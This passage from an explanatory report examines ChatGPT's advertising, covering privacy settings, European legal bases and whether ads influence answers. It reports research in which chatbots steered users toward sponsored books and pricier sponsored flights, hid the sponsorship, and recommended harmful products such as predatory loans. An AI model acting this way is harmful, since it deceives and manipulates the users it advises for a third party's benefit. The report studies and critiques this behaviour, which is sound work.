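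OpenAI also writes in the help article that it chooses ads using information that "stays within ChatGPT". This is wrong as a general description, because OpenAI uses customer lists, which come from outside ChatGPT, to decide who can see an ad. The article mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" elsewhere, but few readers would understand this to include their own email address on a shop's list.

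PPC Land similarly found in April that OpenAI's promises about selling data and keeping conversations private were intact "in letter", but that the flow of purchase data into the company was new. The January and February promises mainly covered what advertisers could learn from OpenAI and barely addressed the information OpenAI could receive from them.

OpenAI also says it doesn't sell personal data, though it may share limited data with marketing partners to advertise its own products on other websites. Users can opt out of this sharing with a marketing privacy control. That control is separate from the switch for personalized ads in ChatGPT, so a user who wants to stop both has to change two settings.

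### Different rules in Europe

OpenAI told European users in August that ads would initially depend on the current topic, general location and type of device. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, OpenAI promised to ask for permission before personalizing ads. In the United States, personalization is on unless the user turns it off.

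OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, sets out the choices for people who don't have Plus or Pro.

| Choice | What OpenAI can use | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads | The current chat, past chats, reactions to ads and information from advertisers | The user's consent |
| Generic ads | The current chat, location, time of day and type of device | Legitimate interests |
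| No ads, with tighter limits | Nothing for choosing ads | None needed |

*Legitimate interests* is a legal basis in European privacy law for using people's personal data without asking them first, unless their rights outweigh the company's reasons. Users have a right to object, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy whether a successful objection would remove generic ads or only move the user to the option with tighter limits.

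Digiday's earlier report, *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules*, described a stricter policy update of 2 June, under which OpenAI would show ads only to people who had explicitly opted in. The August policy requires consent only for personalized ads. Either OpenAI relaxed its plan over the summer, or it always meant the June rule to cover only personalized ads.

Personalized ads were still unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland when OpenAI updated its help article in October. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* says this exception is consistent with OpenAI's promise to ask users for permission, since OpenAI could show generic ads first and ask later. The United Kingdom is covered by the same privacy policy but isn't part of the exception, so OpenAI may already offer personalized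 ads there to users who agree.

OpenAI can count views and clicks for advertisers even when users see only generic ads, because it relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for doing so. Advertisers that use the pixel in Europe must get any consent the law requires from visitors to their own websites.

OpenAI advises advertisers to "avoid" custom audiences in campaigns aimed at the European Economic Area or Switzerland while personalization is unavailable there. It doesn't explain what its system does with a customer list if an advertiser ignores the advice.

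## Whether ads stayed separate from answers

OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers combines three claims: that OpenAI labels ads and separates them from the answer, that the model doesn't see ads when it writes the answer, and that selling ads doesn't affect how OpenAI trains the model or what the model recommends. Confirming one of these claims would not show whether the other two are true.

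| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who has that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ads are labeled and set apart | Screenshots | Any user who sees ads |
| The model doesn't see the ad | The full text OpenAI gives the model before it answers | OpenAI; outsiders can only compare answers |
| Selling ads doesn't shape the model | Training data, training goals and the measures OpenAI uses to choose between versions | OpenAI |

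### Labels and position

There is good evidence that ads were separate from answers on the screen. SE Ranking found every ad below the answer, and Lurie and her colleagues described the ads in their audit as "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", according to Communicate. Both groups collected their ads before OpenAI began showing some ads during image generation.

People seem to prefer a labeled ad near the end of an answer. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a short ad into 258 conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Participants compared the versions in pairs, both with and without a "Sponsored" label. They tended to prefer positions where the ad was harder to notice, and adding the label shifted their preference toward the end of the answer.

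The ads in this experiment were sentences in the running text, while ChatGPT's appear in boxes, so the result supports OpenAI's layout only indirectly. It also suggests a temptation to put unlabeled ads inside answers, since ads there did comparatively better when nothing identified them as ads, and advertisers want people to notice their ads.

Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, has described the layout as a starting point. On launch day, he said in OpenAI Podcast's *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the designers had considered ads that looked "native" to the chat but had chosen the conservative option of keeping ads plainly separate. Three months later, he said OpenAI wanted to make ads "very native", both in how users experience them and in how the system ranks them, according to The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026). A native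 ad can still have a label, but users depend more on noticing it when the ad resembles the answer above it.

### What the model can see

OpenAI writes in its help article that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the model's responses. Awan said on the podcast that the ads are "downstream" of the model. "The model doesn't know whether an ad is there or not", he said, and if a user asks what an ad means, ChatGPT will reply that it doesn't know.

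The ad system is separate from the one that generates answers, but it uses the conversation to find a suitable ad. When personalization is on, the information it can use includes what OpenAI calls "personalized model responses", so ChatGPT's answers can influence which ad appears. OpenAI rules out any influence of ads on answers.

The exception is the "Ask ChatGPT" option, which Awan compared to pasting in a link from the internet and asking about it. In Heath (2026), *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, Simo said the model would then give a neutral assessment. She said it might call one advertiser good and another "not really good", and accepted that some brands would hate this.

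ChatGPT may refer back to a conversation in which a user shared an ad, so a mattress ad shared in March could affect an answer about back pain in April, even with no ad on the screen. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, since the user supplied the ad, but it means the model lacks information about ads only until a user shares one.

Asking ChatGPT whether it can see an ad is a poor test, because a model that could see ads but was told to deny it would give the same answer as one that couldn't. An AdExchanger reporter also found that ChatGPT had been wrong about its own ads. Researchers can record the data that passes between a browser and ChatGPT, which reveals some of the model's web searches and the details behind its product listings. But OpenAI assembles the model's instructions on its own servers, so this method can't reveal them.

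### The discussions in December 2025

Three weeks before OpenAI published its principles, The Information reported that employees had discussed giving "sponsored information preferential treatment" in ChatGPT's responses. Under this idea, AI models would favor sponsored content so that it appeared in answers. The employees had also discussed a notice telling users that the results included sponsored ones. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025) quotes the report at length.

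Press summaries gave the example of someone asking for a mascara. In TMTPost's *OpenAI Said to Explore Advertising in ChatGPT as Monetization Pressures Mount*, a mascara sponsored by the cosmetics chain Sephora appears in response, while in The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses*, the question brings up a Sephora ad. Only a sponsored product among the recommendations would clearly break OpenAI's later promise.

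The mock-ups in the report went less far than the discussions. One put sponsored information in a sidebar next to the answer. Another showed ads only after the user sought more detail, so someone planning a trip to Barcelona would see sponsored tours only after clicking on the Sagrada Família basilica. As The Information's source described them, neither mock-up changed ChatGPT's answer to suit an advertiser.

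OpenAI confirmed it was exploring ads and said any approach would respect people's "trusted relationship" with ChatGPT. According to TMTPost, the company also said it would not alter ChatGPT's main model for advertising, and would use specially built AI systems to judge whether a conversation had commercial intent and to find relevant ads. OpenAI described a similar design after launch.

The report is evidence that people at OpenAI considered letting advertisers pay to influence answers, but not that anyone built a way to do it. It also makes clear that keeping ads separate from answers was a business decision, which no technical obstacle prevents OpenAI from reversing later.

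### What happens when a chatbot promotes products

Several experiments have tested chatbots that promote products inside their answers. OpenAI's format forbids this, so the experiments don't show that OpenAI broke its promise. They do measure the harm the promise is supposed to prevent.

Before ChatGPT had ads, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot on OpenAI's models that worked personalized product mentions into its replies, an experiment they reported in *GenAI Advertising* (2024). They divided 179 people among a version without ads, one with unlabeled ads and one with an ad disclosure. Even among people shown the disclosure, 49 percent noticed no ads. Participants found the responses with unlabeled ads more credible and helpful than the ad-free ones, but once they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked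 the chatbot about the ads instead.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured choices as well as opinions. Its 2,012 participants, all American e-book readers, each picked a book from a catalog of about 5,500 titles and believed they could keep it. The software randomly marked one in five displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

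| How the shop treated sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

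A participant's detection score is the percentage of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. If participants had chosen books at random, about 20 percent of them would have chosen a sponsored one.

Listing sponsored books first made little difference on the search page or in the chatbot. The large effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it was much more likely to attach warnings and caveats to the unsponsored ones. Playing down the alternatives predicted participants' choices better than praise did. A user would have trouble spotting this, because each description might look reasonable on its own.

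The labels and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study could have missed a smaller benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect differences of about 10 points. They also ran the unlabeled version in January and the labeled one in February, with different groups of participants, which makes the comparison less reliable. But more than half of the participants chose a promoted book after the researchers told them what the chatbot would do.

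Participants were also about equally willing across groups to turn down a dollar and keep their book. When they learned which books were sponsored, this willingness fell by about 5 points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted those books. But choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people may resist promotion more when choosing a loan or a laptop.

The comparison between placement and promotion matters most for ChatGPT. An ordinary ChatGPT ad is a placement, and an even weaker one than in the experiment, because it appears outside the list of recommendations. If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's users are closer to the 26.8 percent case than to the 61.2 percent case.

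The 55.5 percent result is more relevant to Sponsored Agents, which promote a business in a labeled conversation. Users who open one presumably expect a sales pitch, but Salvi and colleagues also warned their participants, and the warning did not help much.

### How little it takes to change a recommendation

A company can make a model favor a sponsor by changing its instructions, without retraining it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The researchers used the *system prompt*, the instructions that a company gives a chatbot and users normally don't see, to suggest prioritizing certain airlines that paid a commission. They worded this as a suggestion so that each model could decide how far to follow it. Each model then had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

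Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of runs, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it 64 percent of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49 percent of the time to users whose messages suggested a disadvantaged one.

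Models that resisted the sponsor did not always disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the more restrained models, failed to disclose it in 98 percent of cases, and GPT-5.1 in 89 percent. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan, 71 percent of the time.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also provides no evidence about the system prompt OpenAI uses. But it shows that one sentence, which users would never see, can be enough to turn advice into advertising. Good behavior by the model is therefore weak protection, and the independence of ChatGPT's answers depends on OpenAI not adding such a sentence.

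Users may have a simple defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports repeating Wu and colleagues' experiments on twelve models and getting similar results for the central finding. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) to the user's question removed the preference for sponsored flights on every model. The exception was harmful sponsored products, for which the paper describes users' own precautions as insufficient.

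### Comparing answers with and without ads

Outsiders can't read OpenAI's system prompt, but they can look for its effects. If ads influence answers, ChatGPT should recommend a company more often when that company's ad is present, or after the company starts buying ads.

So far, there is only indirect evidence on whether ads affected answers. SE Ranking found that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63 percent of ad placements and mentioned its brand in 4.44 percent. Search Engine Land concluded that buying an ad doesn't appear to make a brand significantly more likely to feature in the answer. The low figures are evidence against a system that inserts the sponsor's name into every answer. They don't rule out a small boost, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands without the ads. If the usual rate was 3 percent, 4.44 percent would be an increase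 of nearly half.

A better test would send the same questions from two groups of Free accounts, one with ads and one with the Ads-Free option. OpenAI says in its help article that Ads-Free doesn't change how ChatGPT answers, so the recommendations should match apart from random variation. Plus accounts would be a worse comparison because they have access to stronger models.

Researchers would need to assign accounts to the two groups at random. In ordinary accounts, comparing answers that happened to have an ad with answers that didn't would not be enough, because the ad system can use ChatGPT's responses to choose ads. If an answer recommends meal kits, the system might show a meal-kit ad. A brand and its ad would then appear together more often than by chance, even if the ad had no effect on the answer.

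Random variation in the answers is also a serious problem. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. The recommended products often changed between repeats. For 27 to 40 percent of the questions, depending on the system, some repeats called a product the "best" and others didn't.

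With answers this variable, a small bias takes a lot of data to find. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), the number of answers needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of answers that recommend the brand without ads, and p₂ is the share with them. If ChatGPT recommends a hotel chain in 20 percent of its answers without ads, researchers would need about 290 answers per group to detect an ad-driven increase to 30 percent, and about 6,500 per group to detect an increase to 22 percent.

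Not every conversation has an ad, so researchers would need to run even more sessions. In Lurie's audit, 10 to 14 percent of sessions with product recommendation questions had ads, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. At 12 percent, collecting 6,500 answers with ads would take about 54,000 sessions, and many of those ads would come from companies other than the hotel chain.

Researchers can't save effort by using the API, which software developers use to send questions to OpenAI's models, instead of ChatGPT's website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the website and, a fraction of a second later, to the API. On average, the two answers shared only 12 percent of their source websites. The website also doesn't show logged-out users which model wrote an answer, so researchers could unknowingly mix two models in a comparison.

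### Comparing answers before and after

Seer Interactive compared ChatGPT's answers over time and found that the number of citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4 starting on 1 December 2025, 46 days before OpenAI announced the ads. Seer called this a "smoking gun" and argued that OpenAI had been preparing its algorithm for advertising.

The timing doesn't support that conclusion. OpenAI changes ChatGPT frequently for many reasons, and in December Altman had told staff to put product improvements ahead of ads. More citations also don't obviously benefit advertisers, who weren't yet buying anything.

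Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* reports a shift in the opposite direction, with citations reaching their lowest point three weeks after ads launched. But OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant at the same time and described it as designed to synthesize information instead of listing web addresses. The new model is the simpler explanation, though comparing dates can't separate its effect from that of the ads.

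Comparing brands would solve part of this problem. Researchers could follow companies that start buying ads and similar companies that don't. A new model would affect both groups, so only a larger rise among the buyers would suggest a link. Even then, a company that starts advertising in ChatGPT may launch a product or seek press coverage in the same month, and ChatGPT could pick that up from the web.

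In the cleanest version, the researchers would buy ads for a small company in randomly chosen weeks, ask ChatGPT the same questions every day, and check whether it recommended the company more often in the weeks with ads. Because the weeks would be random, a product launch or model update would be no more likely to fall in weeks with ads than in weeks without them. Ads Manager makes this affordable, but no one appears to have published such a test. It would show whether ChatGPT favored a company for advertising, but not whether the model had a more general bias.

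### Why training is hardest to check

All these tests compare ChatGPT with ads to ChatGPT without them. They could miss an effect of the advertising business on how OpenAI trains the model, because people with and without ads may use the same model. In that case, a Plus subscriber who never sees an ad could still get advice influenced by advertising.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in a way that makes the difficulty precise:

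influence = P(product, with the intervention) − P(product, without it)

P is the probability that the model recommends a product or that the user selects it, for the same user and situation. If the intervention is an ad or a line in the system prompt, someone can remove it and measure the probability without it. For a choice made during training, that measurement would require a model that OpenAI never built.

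Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four levels. A model can mention a product, frame a subject in a way that helps a category of products, direct users toward an action, or shape their preferences over time. An outsider can search answers for brand names, but the other levels leave fewer visible signs. For example, if a model became slightly more likely to suggest replacing a worn-out sofa rather than repairing it, furniture companies in general would benefit, even though the answer named no brand and no advertiser had paid for it.

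Training could produce such a tendency in several ways. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes teaching a model from selected examples of well-placed ads, then training it further on whether users accept or reject ads. The proposal concerns sponsored content inside responses and does not describe OpenAI's methods. A company could also affect the model without training it on any ads. If it tested two versions and released the one that earned more revenue per user, it might unintentionally favor the version that more often turned conversations toward shopping.

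No public evidence shows that OpenAI does either. On the podcast, Awan said answers had to be independent of ads "in how the models are trained" as well as visually. His statement addresses training more clearly than the help article's sentence on separate systems, which could be true even if ad revenue influenced the choice of model.

The podcast's host asked whether ads and the model would still be separate after ten years, with a whole division in charge of ad revenue. Awan answered that OpenAI's business is trust, and that it ranks user trust first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue. Altman had made a similar argument about trust in 2025, and Hitzig's warning about gradual pressure applies to both arguments.

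Even if ChatGPT's recommendations were clearly biased, ads might not be the cause. OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers and its access to Reddit's data can affect which sources ChatGPT uses. Companies also write web pages to get chatbots to recommend them, without paying OpenAI. Qiu and Mei point out that paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products and manipulation by outsiders can look alike in the answers, although each needs a different remedy.

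Distinguishing them requires internal records, and European law may provide some access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that OpenAI must now undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data, and address systemic risks, including risks to consumers who buy online. An auditor with access to OpenAI's release decisions could check whether the company uses ad revenue as a measure when choosing between two versions of the model.
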